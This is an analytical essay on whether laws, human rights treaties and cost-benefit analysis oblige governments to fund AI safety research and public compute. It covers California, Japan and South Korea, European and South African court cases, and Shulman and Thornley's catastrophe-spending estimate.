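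Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan's AI Promotion Law Is Now Official* reports a budget of 502.7 billion yen (roughly $3 billion) for AI development in fiscal 2026, most of it for robotics infrastructure and for AI that handles images and sound as well as text. The figure may be unreliable, because the article gives the wrong date for the act and attributes the commitment to the law, which specifies no amount. If the figure is roughly right, Japan is spending heavily on AI, but the total does not show how much goes to preventing serious harm.

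### South Korea's safety institute and data centres

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as the first national law to combine an AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation. Some translations, including CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, call it a "framework act". Framework acts set aims and assign tasks but leave much of the detail to decrees and budgets.

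Of the three laws, only South Korea's provides for a body devoted to AI safety, but it does not require the government to run one. Under Article 12, as passed, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute, a discretionary power like the European Commission's power to test models. Under Article 13, the government "may" also support various research projects. The government does have a legal duty to promote data centres. Under Article 25, it "shall" pursue policies to encourage their construction and operation, and it may help small businesses and research institutes to use them.

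The government opened the institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly voted on the act. Japan founded its own safety institute in February 2024, more than a year before its law. Writing an existing body into statute can help protect it, as supporters of the American testing centre hope, but a clause that uses "may" gives little protection, because a minister could close the institute without breaking the law.

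The act does not set a budget. The government proposed spending about 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's amount. That total combines research, computing power, training and help for industry, so it does not show how much goes to safety.

The act provides for fines on companies, but no comparable penalty applies to a government that neglects the support clauses. The fines are on hold because the Ministry of Science and ICT announced with its draft decree that there would be a grace period of at least a year.

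### Who could enforce these duties

| | California | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | A consortium and the Government Operations Agency | The national government | The government, mainly the science minister |
| To whom | The Legislature, which would receive the report | Nobody in particular; research institutes and businesses would benefit | Nobody in particular; industry and researchers would benefit |
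| What is owed | A plan for a public cluster | A national plan, and "necessary" measures for research and shared facilities | A national plan and policies to promote data centres; the safety institute is optional |
| Is an amount fixed? | No | No | No |
| Can anyone enforce it? | Not before an appropriation; afterwards, perhaps a court | The act provides no remedy | The act provides no remedy for missing support |

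California's duty is the hardest of the three to enforce before it is funded, but the easiest afterward. Once money is appropriated, a court could order the agency to submit the report, because the law specifies the document and its date. A Japanese court would find it far harder to order "necessary" financial measures, because the judges would have to decide what was necessary and, in effect, write part of the budget.

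Courts can sometimes order a state agency to pay even when lawmakers have not appropriated money for the payment. In *Mandel v. Myers* (1981), California's Supreme Court allowed a judge to make a state department pay a debt from its general operating funds, although lawmakers had refused to fund that payment. Someone who wanted the CalCompute report could not easily use this precedent, because the department in *Mandel* already owed the money, whereas under SB 53 the agency owes nothing until the Legislature funds the work.

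California has made a more enforceable promise to its cities and counties. In 2004 it cut a vehicle fee that had supported them and guaranteed them replacement payments that rise with property values. The law specifies who gets paid and how to calculate the payment, so a county can work out what it is owed. No university can do that under SB 53, or under the Japanese or Korean law. Even so, the state has covered only part of a shortfall in San Mateo County, which puts its claim at $156,989,744 and has gone to court over the state's budget. Staff of the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 recommended giving counties no money for new purposes until the lawsuit was over.

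### Why legislatures leave out the sum

The most ordinary reason is that different people control laws and budgets. South Korea's constitution bars the National Assembly from increasing or adding spending items without the executive's consent. Its members can write a duty to promote data centres into law, but they cannot fund it on their own. In California, a bill that spends from the state's general fund outside the budget usually needs a two-thirds vote, while SB 53 needed only a majority. Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats, so they might have passed a funded version, but leaving out the money made the bill easier to pass.

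Lawmakers also want to be able to change their minds about spending. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes a final agreement that reduced future deficits while delaying, softening or rejecting proposed cuts to safety-net programmes. Fixing a sum for computing would have protected it from that bargaining, although families losing benefits arguably have a stronger claim to the money than researchers waiting for chips.

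There is also a good practical reason to leave the cost of the cluster out of the law. Nobody knew what CalCompute would cost, which is why the consortium's report has to include an estimate. Prices and hardware also change quickly, so a figure written into law in 2025 could be badly wrong by 2028. These reasons don't justify leaving out the cost of the report, which officials could have estimated much as they estimated the cost of a civil rights office.

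Some of the motive is political. When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented CalCompute as the law's contribution to innovation, saying the law "establishes a new consortium". Two weeks later Marketplace (2025) reported that California had launched an initiative to look into a public cluster for startups and non-profit researchers, though the state had launched nothing that could operate. The clause let the governor and the bill's sponsors show that a law regulating AI companies also offered something to smaller firms and universities, without cutting anything else to pay for it.

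Signalling can be sincere, since a law can express an intention that later budgets carry out. But governments get credit when they sign the law and pay only when they fund it, so they are likely to leave some of these promises unkept.

### Whether the clauses achieve anything

One view is that such clauses are empty. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, describes many of the Japanese act's provisions as "foundational guidelines" for national and local governments, which in effect means duties that nobody can enforce. In California, 14 months after the governor signed SB 53, there is no sign of a consortium. Japan and South Korea set up their safety institutes before passing these laws, so neither law was responsible for them.

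The other assessment is that these clauses lead to funding by creating bodies, reports and expectations. Japan provides the best evidence. Its act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member, and required a national AI plan approved by the cabinet. The government has since adopted the plan. A finance ministry can ignore a vague duty more easily than a plan that the whole cabinet has approved. It is harder to show that the act increased spending, because a government that thought Japan was falling behind would probably have spent more on AI anyway.

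California's clause has at least kept the idea of public compute under discussion. After the veto of SB 1047, an opinion piece in CalMatters (2025) argued that CalCompute still deserved attention, and the proposal returned in SB 53 later that year. The coalition is now looking for people to nominate to the consortium and lobbying for the appropriation. Under the name CalCompute, it has also asked donors for about $13,700 to write a report on the same subjects as the consortium's, by the same deadline. A report by volunteers would not fulfill the state's duty, because the law requires one from the 14 appointed members. But a good one could save the consortium time, and lawmakers could no longer use the excuse that nobody has studied the costs.

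These volunteers have some reason to be disappointed but not much of a claim against the state, because the law made the work explicitly conditional on an appropriation. Voters who heard only the governor's announcement have a stronger complaint.

However, demand for public computing in California does not depend on the clause. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The colleges want an alternative to buying commercial products such as ChatGPT. If they succeed, California could get public AI infrastructure while CalCompute remains unbuilt.

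The second assessment seems right about how these laws can work, but it gives safety researchers less reason for optimism. The bodies these laws create tend to pursue the aims written into the laws, and most of those aims concern growth. Japan's reported budget fits this pattern, and CalCompute might too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the law itself mentions research that benefits the public and wider access to computing, and it leaves the consortium to recommend who gets to use CalCompute. If funded, CalCompute could therefore serve startups and crop scientists without ever being used to test a frontier model.

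A legislature could make such a duty firmer without fixing an amount. It could require the government to publish its spending on AI safety each year and explain any decrease, which would cost little and let voters check the record. It could let a programme spend its own income without a yearly vote, as California does with the fees from a public broadband network. Or it could reserve a share of the AI budget for safety. One per cent of Japan's reported AI budget would be about 5 billion yen, or roughly $30 million, and the amount would grow whenever the government spent more on promoting AI. Someone would have to decide what counts as safety, as with reserved computing time.

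## Whether human rights law requires protection: the Swiss climate case

Legislators can repeal the clauses they wrote in California, Japan and South Korea. A human rights treaty is harder to escape, because it lets outside judges find a government at fault even when its own parliament is satisfied. The European Court of Human Rights found Switzerland at fault over climate change in April 2024. The Court hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. No court appears to have applied the ruling to AI safety, so applying it there is an inference. But the case shows how judges treat a government that has neglected a large danger that builds up over years.

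### Who sued, and what the judges decided

According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, the association KlimaSeniorinnen had more than 2,000 members, all older women and a third of them over 75. Heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. In 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to do more about climate change. The environment department refused to consider the request, and two Swiss courts dismissed the appeals. One court noted that women over 75 were not the only people affected.

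The Strasbourg judges also rejected the four women's own complaints. An individual had to show intense exposure to the harm and a pressing need for personal protection, and the judges found no critical medical condition that ordinary precautions against heat could not relieve. But they let the association sue on its members' behalf without proving that any of them met this standard. That removed the obstacle that had defeated Nafisa Hoodbhoy in Washington, where she had no claim of her own because many other people shared the danger.

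In the *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. The court read Article 8 as including a right to effective protection by the state from the serious harm that climate change does to people's lives, health and quality of life. It did not rule on Article 2, the right to life, and called it "more questionable" whether that article applied.

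Switzerland had a duty to its people to adopt rules capable of limiting climate change and to apply them in practice. The judges asked whether it had set a date for carbon neutrality and an overall limit on future emissions, adopted intermediate targets, shown that it was meeting them, kept them up to date and acted in good time. A single shortcoming would not necessarily have breached the duty, but Switzerland had several. Its law required a 20% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although the government's own assessment in 2009 had found that industrialised countries needed to cut 25% to 40%. The actual cut averaged about 11% between 2013 and 2020. Voters rejected a stricter law in a referendum in June 2021. Parliament then passed a stopgap that ran to 2024 and a climate act with targets from 2031, which left 2025 to 2030 without targets.

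The government had also never calculated a carbon budget, the total that the country could still emit. It argued that no established method existed, but the judges were not persuaded. The association had produced an estimate, which suggested that under current plans Switzerland would use up its equal per-person share of the world's remaining emissions by about 2034.

The judges gave Switzerland little freedom over the aim but a great deal over the means, including how to set priorities and use its resources. They ordered no particular law or spending. Switzerland had to pay €80,000 towards the association's legal costs but no damages, which the association had not asked for. Strasbourg Observers (2024), a human rights law blog, described recognising positive duties on climate change as probably the Court's most consequential and disputed step.

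### What Switzerland has done since

Swiss politicians at first disputed the ruling. Delfi's *Šveitsi parlament lükkas inimõiguste kohtu kliimaotsuse tagasi* reports that in June 2024 the lower house of parliament voted 111 to 72 for a declaration that the judges had exceeded their powers and disregarded Swiss democracy. In August the government said that judges must not widen the Convention's scope.

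The gap in the targets closed, but the ruling probably contributed little. The taz article *Klage der „KlimaSeniorinnen“: Schweiz ignoriert Klimaurteil* notes that on 15 March 2024, less than four weeks before the judgment, Switzerland had presented a revised law covering the years to 2030. The judges had considered only the law in force in mid-February.

A committee of the Council of Europe's member governments checks whether states comply. Swissinfo reported that, after the committee's review in March 2025, one of the association's lawyers said it was demanding a carbon budget from Switzerland. By September the committee had settled for less. In the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), it welcomed the new laws and accepted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It also invited Switzerland to consider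 an independent body to monitor its climate policy. Switzerland declined, though cost can hardly have been the main obstacle, since Blick's *Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?* puts the budget of the British equivalent at £6 million to £7 million.

More than two years after losing the case, Switzerland has a legal framework but may lack the money to carry it out. In August 2026 the environment minister, Albert Rösti, said that budget cuts would make the 2030 target hard to meet. Switzerland planned to buy many of its emissions reductions abroad, and Rösti did not see where the government would find the extra 300 to 400 million francs, according to blue News' *Rösti* (2026). On 4 December the Council of Europe announced that the case would stay open, citing a risk that Switzerland would miss the target. Boursorama's *La Suisse à nouveau épinglée pour inaction climatique* reports that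 the next review is due by December 2027.

### What authorities knew or ought to have known

The Swiss ruling adapted older cases about the right to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The judges held that when the police know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people from someone's criminal acts, they must take reasonable steps that might be expected to avoid it. But the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities, who have to set priorities with limited resources. The family lost this part of the case because the judges found no decisive stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger.

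*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a danger to a whole neighbourhood. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, nine of them relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The judges found a breach of the right to life even though nobody could have named the victims in advance. They also concluded that a gas-extraction system could have worked without diverting too much of the state's money.

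In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz after officials had ignored requests to repair a damaged dam and set up observation posts. Russia lost as well, but the judges said that the rule against excessive burdens carries more weight when the threat is a natural event beyond human control than when it comes from a dangerous human activity. Building AI is a human activity, so courts should give less weight to a tight budget when a government fails to guard against its dangers than when it fails to guard against a mudslide.

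### A hypothetical claim against Britain

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply the right to life to the risks of AI and point to climate lawsuits as a model for litigants. Britain would be an obvious defendant because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A future British government might, for example, close the AI Security Institute, repeal any rules on developers and ignore warnings that their models could help hackers shut down hospitals. An association of patients might then complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

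The patients could easily show that the danger was foreseeable by pointing to the attack on Hugging Face and the flaws in PHP. This would be harder if their complaint were about humans losing control of AI altogether, because no comparable event has happened.

Official acknowledgement of the risk would also help them. In the climate case, the judges relied on the fact that neither Switzerland nor the governments supporting it denied the climate emergency. Britain hosted the 2023 summit at which 28 countries and the EU declared that advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These statements would make it awkward for a later government to claim it did not know of the risk. But they committed Britain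 to very little, whereas the Strasbourg judges could measure Switzerland against the Paris Agreement. The Council of Europe has its own convention on AI, but its drafters deliberately kept the principles general.

The analogy is weakest on scientific consensus. The judges relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings no government in the case had challenged. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, is newer and describes much deeper disagreement among experts. Druzin and colleagues compensate for the weaker consensus by invoking the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm.

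There is some legal authority for this. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, endorsed a precautionary approach in 2019, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also endorsed one, but both were discussing the environment. The article also cites *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which islanders complained that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The committee found violations of other rights, but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from a distant AI catastrophe.

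The article acknowledges a weaker reading of the principle, under which precaution permits a state to regulate an uncertain danger but doesn't require it to. Critics add that the benefits of AI are certain and its worst risks speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precaution, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good reply to people who want no regulation at all, but it shows only that precaution is sensible, not that the law requires it. The patients would do better to rely on the danger of hacking, because that argument doesn't need the precautionary principle.

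Claimants would also have to connect the government's failure to the danger. The Strasbourg test is fairly generous. Claimants must show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, but they need not prove that the harm would otherwise not have occurred. Compulsory testing of AI models for hacking ability would probably meet this standard. A single alignment grant probably would not, though a whole programme of grants might. For example, if each of 60 independent projects had a 2% chance of producing a useful safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Climate lawyers don't need such a calculation, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little.

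When Switzerland pointed to its small share of global emissions, the judges replied that each state answers for its own share whatever others do. Britain could offer a similar defence, that most frontier models come from America. A state's share of emissions can be measured, but it is much less clear what Britain's share would be if a gang in a third country attacked a hospital in Leeds with help from a model trained in California. Britain could still strengthen the hospital's defences and set conditions for selling the model at home.

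People outside Britain would get even less from the Convention. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the same judges refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The Convention does not bind the United States or China.

Finally, judges would find it hard to decide what Britain should have done. A climate plan can set a target in tonnes of emissions, but AI risk has no agreed unit, so judges could not ask for an equivalent of a carbon budget. They could still ask for a responsible authority, compulsory tests, deadlines and an emergency plan.

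In one respect, though, AI is an easier case than climate change. The European Court of Human Rights treated climate change as a new kind of problem because emissions come from housing, farming, transport and nearly everything else people do. A handful of known companies train frontier models, in data centres that inspectors can visit. That situation looks more like the rubbish tip in Istanbul, so the patients' lawyers might rely more on *Öneryıldız* than on the Swiss ruling. They might have to, because the judges designed the special rule on associations for climate cases. Without that rule, each patient would have to show a personal risk, and the Court accepts complaints about future harm only in exceptional circumstances.

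### A protective framework or a research budget

Even if the patients won, Britain would probably not have to pay for alignment research. None of the judges' five questions to Switzerland concerned a sum of money. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues for a duty to assess the dangers of AI continuously, license and supervise its developers, and provide a remedy when someone is hurt, but it leaves the form of regulation open. A government could do all this without awarding research grants.

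The government could not do this without spending money, however. The Convention requires states to apply their rules in practice, so a licensing law with no inspectors would be likely to lead to a breach. Earlier environmental cases also require "appropriate investigations and studies" before a government decides how to handle a complex danger, and public access to the conclusions. The government could employ testers or make developers pay for them, as under a clearinghouse, but it could not leave the models unexamined. Nor could it easily keep every result secret, as the American government has done since June 2026.

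Human rights law therefore provides a stronger basis for evaluation access than for research funding or public compute. It supports funding for alignment research only indirectly, at best, if a state can show no other way of learning how to protect people. The Convention gives researchers almost no basis for claiming computing time.

Judges may come closest to ordering expenditure when a specific safeguard is cheap and known to work, as the gas-extraction system in Istanbul was. A routine security patch might also qualify if a health ministry refused to install it on hospital computers. Alignment researchers have not yet found a comparable safeguard.

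### Private violence and the US Constitution

American constitutional law starts from the opposite position. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin social workers had recorded signs that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him, but left the boy at home. In 1984, when Joshua was four, another beating caused severe brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the county had not violated the Constitution. The due process clause forbids a state to take people's lives or liberty without due process of law. The majority held that it does not generally oblige the state to protect people from each other, though Wisconsin could create such a duty by statute.

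In a comparable case, *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had breached the Convention's ban on inhuman treatment. A local authority had left four children for more than four years with parents it knew were neglecting and abusing them.

*DeShaney* has exceptions. The government must protect people it holds in custody, and many lower courts also recognise a duty when officials have created or increased the danger. Someone harmed by AI might try to use the second exception against the federal government if it had blocked state safety laws. But courts that accept this exception usually require extreme misconduct and a danger to a particular person or small group, so a claim on behalf of the general public would almost certainly fail.

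Justice William Brennan's dissent offers a better moral argument than the case law does. Wisconsin had set up an agency to deal with child abuse, so neighbours, doctors and police reported their suspicions to it and took no further action. Brennan argued that by taking over the task and then doing nothing, the state left Joshua worse off than if it had never offered to help. The same concern applies to the European Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules on frontier models.

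Because of *DeShaney*, an American duty to fund AI safety work would have to come from Congress or the states. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, is therefore among the countries where a court is least likely to impose one.

### The right to benefit from science

Another treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, deals with science directly. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and requires states to take the steps needed to develop and spread science and to respect researchers' freedom. Britain, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea have joined the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

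In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that states should use their own resources to advance science and ensure that people benefit from it. This is closer to a duty to fund research than the right to life is. It also gives some support to public compute, since scientists cannot do much of modern science without access to modern equipment. The committee also endorsed precaution towards technologies that might do unacceptable harm.

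But the covenant's standard, known as progressive realisation, is flexible. A state must take steps towards the full realisation of each right "to the maximum of its available resources". It need not achieve this at once, and a poor country may move more slowly than a rich one. The committee still expects states to move as quickly as they can, meet a minimum level of each right and have very good reasons for deliberately reducing protection.

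The last requirement may not help a safety researcher whose programme is about to close. A government that cut AI safety research from €50 million to €20 million while raising its total science budget from €10 billion to €11 billion could plausibly say that it was advancing the right to science, because Article 15 does not put alignment ahead of astronomy or cancer research. A company could even cite the same right in favour of building more powerful AI sooner, because people would benefit from the discoveries.

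Article 15 gives researchers a clearer claim when the state obstructs their work. A government that prosecuted careful outside testers of AI systems would interfere with scientific freedom.

### A dying man and a hospital's budget

South Africa's constitution includes social rights that people can enforce in court, so its judges have had to decide what happens when the state lacks the money to fulfil them. Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41, had diabetes, heart disease and failing kidneys. Regular dialysis would have prolonged his life. The state hospital in Durban had too few machines, so it generally reserved long-term dialysis for patients who were eligible for a kidney transplant, and Soobramoney's heart disease ruled him out.

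In *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health, KwaZulu-Natal* (1997), the Constitutional Court upheld the hospital's refusal to treat Soobramoney, who died soon afterwards. The constitution forbids denying anyone emergency treatment, but the judges held that a chronic illness needing dialysis several times a week was not an emergency. The ordinary right to health care depended on available resources. The hospital had applied rational guidelines fairly, and the judges were unwilling to override decisions health authorities had made in good faith.

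Soobramoney's claim was stronger than almost any that could arise over AI safety, because everyone knew who would die, when, and which treatment would delay it. If a limited budget was enough to defeat his claim, it would usually defeat a claim for state funding of research that might reduce a risk everyone shares. The hospital did have to give reasons, however, so a government that spent nothing on protection against AI and could not explain why would have a weaker defence.

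### Duties to avoid, protect and aid

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue gave a moral argument that fits the European cases well. He held that physical security and subsistence are basic because nobody can really enjoy any other right without them. A right to vote, for example, is worth little to someone thugs will beat up at the polling station. Each basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those whom protection has failed.

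The duty to avoid is negative and would, for example, bar a state from running public services on dangerous software. The duty to protect people from AI would mean controlling what developers release and helping hospitals resist attack. The duty to aid would include restoring a hospital's computers and treating the patients who missed their operations. *DeShaney* allows a state that performs the first duty perfectly to fail badly at the second, but *Osman* does not.

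Research funding falls mainly under the duty to protect, but only indirectly, because the state pays to find out how people could be protected. Shue thought society must guarantee rights only against standard threats, which are common, serious and possible to remedy. AI-assisted hacking has become common enough to qualify. A takeover by an AI system has never happened, and nobody knows whether there is a remedy. Someone who expects such a disaster could reply that a threat which kills everyone cannot become common before governments respond to it. That seems a good reason to extend Shue's account to grave new dangers, if they are likely enough.

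### Whether judges should decide what to spend

Suppose a court accepted all this and ordered Britain to spend another £100 million a year on AI safety. The money would have to come from somewhere, perhaps from hospitals, and the patients who lost out would have had no part in the case. Judges in a lawsuit hear one claim in detail and very little about the claims that compete with it. They also have no special knowledge of how much spending is enough, which even the members of Congress who know most about the American testing centre could not work out.

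Another objection is democratic, because Swiss voters had themselves rejected the stricter climate law. Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had exceeded its "legitimate and permissible" remit, in the words of a press report cited by the law professor Eckes.

The majority of judges at the European Court of Human Rights had anticipated this. They accepted that judges cannot replace legislators, but held that a majority vote does not free a state from its legal obligations. They also saw a particular weakness in democratic decisions about climate change, because future generations will bear much of the harm and cannot vote today. The same is true of some AI risks, but less so of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, whose victims can already vote.

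South African judges have found a middle way by reviewing a government's reasons without writing its budget. In *Minister of Health v. Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the government had restricted nevirapine, which reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV, to a few test sites, although the manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years. The Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction and make nevirapine available in public hospitals where doctors thought it necessary. The order had costs, such as training counsellors, but the judges knew what the drug did and that the state could afford it. Judges who ordered a government to fund alignment research would not know which projects would work or how many would be enough.

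## Pricing a programme against other public spending: Shulman and Thornley's package

Judges are reluctant to decide how much a government should spend on protecting people, but economists do so with cost-benefit analysis, which compares a programme's benefits, expressed in money, with its costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They concluded that the US government should spend much more on such measures than it does, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans who are alive today.

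### The value of a statistical life

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths prevented with money spent. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The figure applies only to small risks spread over many people. Hardly anyone would agree to die for $7 million, and a country might well spend more than that to rescue one trapped miner.

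Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their choices. People buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and they demand higher wages to service nuclear reactors or fly new planes. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Wages are an imperfect guide, because someone who takes a dangerous job may underestimate the danger or have no better offer.

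Agencies also discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones, partly because money could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. At 7% a year, $1 invested today grows to $1.97 in ten years, so a benefit of $1.97 in ten years counts as $1 now. The White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try rates of 3% and 7%.

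Over long periods, the discount rate can decide the result. Preventing a death a century from now counts for less than one eight-hundredth as much as preventing one today at a rate of 7%, and about a nineteenth as much at 3%. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. That is a good objection to discounting out of impatience, but the lost return on the money is a real cost. Over ten years, the choice between 3% and 7% changes the result by less than half.

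### From a small cut in risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They judge that their package would cut the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in five steps.

1. The chance of a global catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points.
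3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it would return about $1.60 in benefits for every dollar spent. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

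Most of these assumptions count against the package. The calculation uses the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and it treats all the money as spent on the first day and all the benefit as arriving on the last. It leaves out the benefits to foreigners and of preventing smaller disasters. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the return rises to more than $20 per dollar. But most of that increase comes from the fivefold change in the package's estimated effect, which is the input with the least evidence. On the cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if it cuts the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

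The five steps do not include the size of the risk itself, which matters because no programme can remove more risk than there is. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the next century carries a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, a 3% chance of one caused by an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17% for the century or, if the risk is constant, 1.85% for the next decade. The package would then need to remove slightly more than a twentieth of the risk.

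These are informed guesses about events that have never happened. The figure for AI also covers more than mass death. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and people could permanently lose control of their future to AI systems without most of them dying. Someone could therefore accept Ord's 10% and still think the chance that AI kills 5 billion people is much lower.

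### How little of the package is for AI

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | 176.4 |
| A national network that monitors water for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance | Up to 10 |
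| Total | Up to 319.6 |

Measures against biological threats make up about 94% of the cost, and AI safety and governance about 3%. Shulman and Thornley say the AI money could fund work on alignment, interpretability and AI governance, but they do not price individual projects. The Technology Policy Institute complains in *AI Governance* (2026) that "AI safety" means at least four different things in different communities. A government that accepted the $10 billion would still have to decide what to spend it on.

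The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement about the whole package, so nobody can calculate the return on the AI part from it. If AI's share of the benefit matched its share of the cost, the AI spending would cut the risk by about 0.003 points and return $2 per dollar. If its share of the benefit instead matched its share of the risk in Ord's estimates, the spending would cut the risk by about 0.056 points and return $36 per dollar. The AI spending could also achieve nothing, and the package might still pass a cost-benefit test because of its pandemic measures.

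A break-even analysis avoids this problem by calculating how large a programme's benefit must be to equal its cost. On the cautious assumptions, cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 chance in 65,000. That would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation, ten years from now. Each American would in effect pay $30 over the decade to reduce their own risk of death by about 1 in 116,000.

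How hard it is to reduce the risk by 0.0015 percentage points depends on how dangerous AI is. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century works out at about 1% for a decade, and the programme would have to remove about one part in 700 of that. If the risk for the decade is 1 in 10,000, it would have to remove about 15%. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the programme could not pay for itself by preventing catastrophe even if it eliminated the risk completely. People who think an AI catastrophe is practically impossible can therefore reject the spending without disputing the economics.

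Shulman and Thornley relied partly on a 2022 survey of AI researchers, which gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2059. AI has advanced quickly since then, and Fist, Khan and colleagues describe it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. If dangerous systems arrive sooner than the survey suggested, more of the century's risk falls in the next decade, which strengthens the case for spending. But if a research grant takes eight years to produce a useful method, the method may then come too late.

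### Whether anyone could know that it works

If a government spent the $10 billion and no catastrophe had occurred by 2036, it would have learned almost nothing about whether the programme worked, because that was the most likely outcome even without the programme. No experiment can detect a change of 1 in 65,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened.

Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining an enormous set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. For the AI money alone, the bar would be one world in 65,000.

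The trouble is that people have no feel for numbers this small. One world in 65,000 and one in 6.5 million sound much alike, but the programme breaks even on the first and loses 99% of its money on the second. It is more informative to split the claim into parts that people can argue about. Suppose that:

- the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is 1%;
- one in ten such catastrophes is of a kind that better research could prevent;
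- the extra money has a 10% chance of producing the necessary method in time;
- the developer whose system is dangerous has a 20% chance of using it.

Multiplying these invented figures gives a reduction of 0.002 points, so the programme passes, but it would fail if any one of them were half as large.

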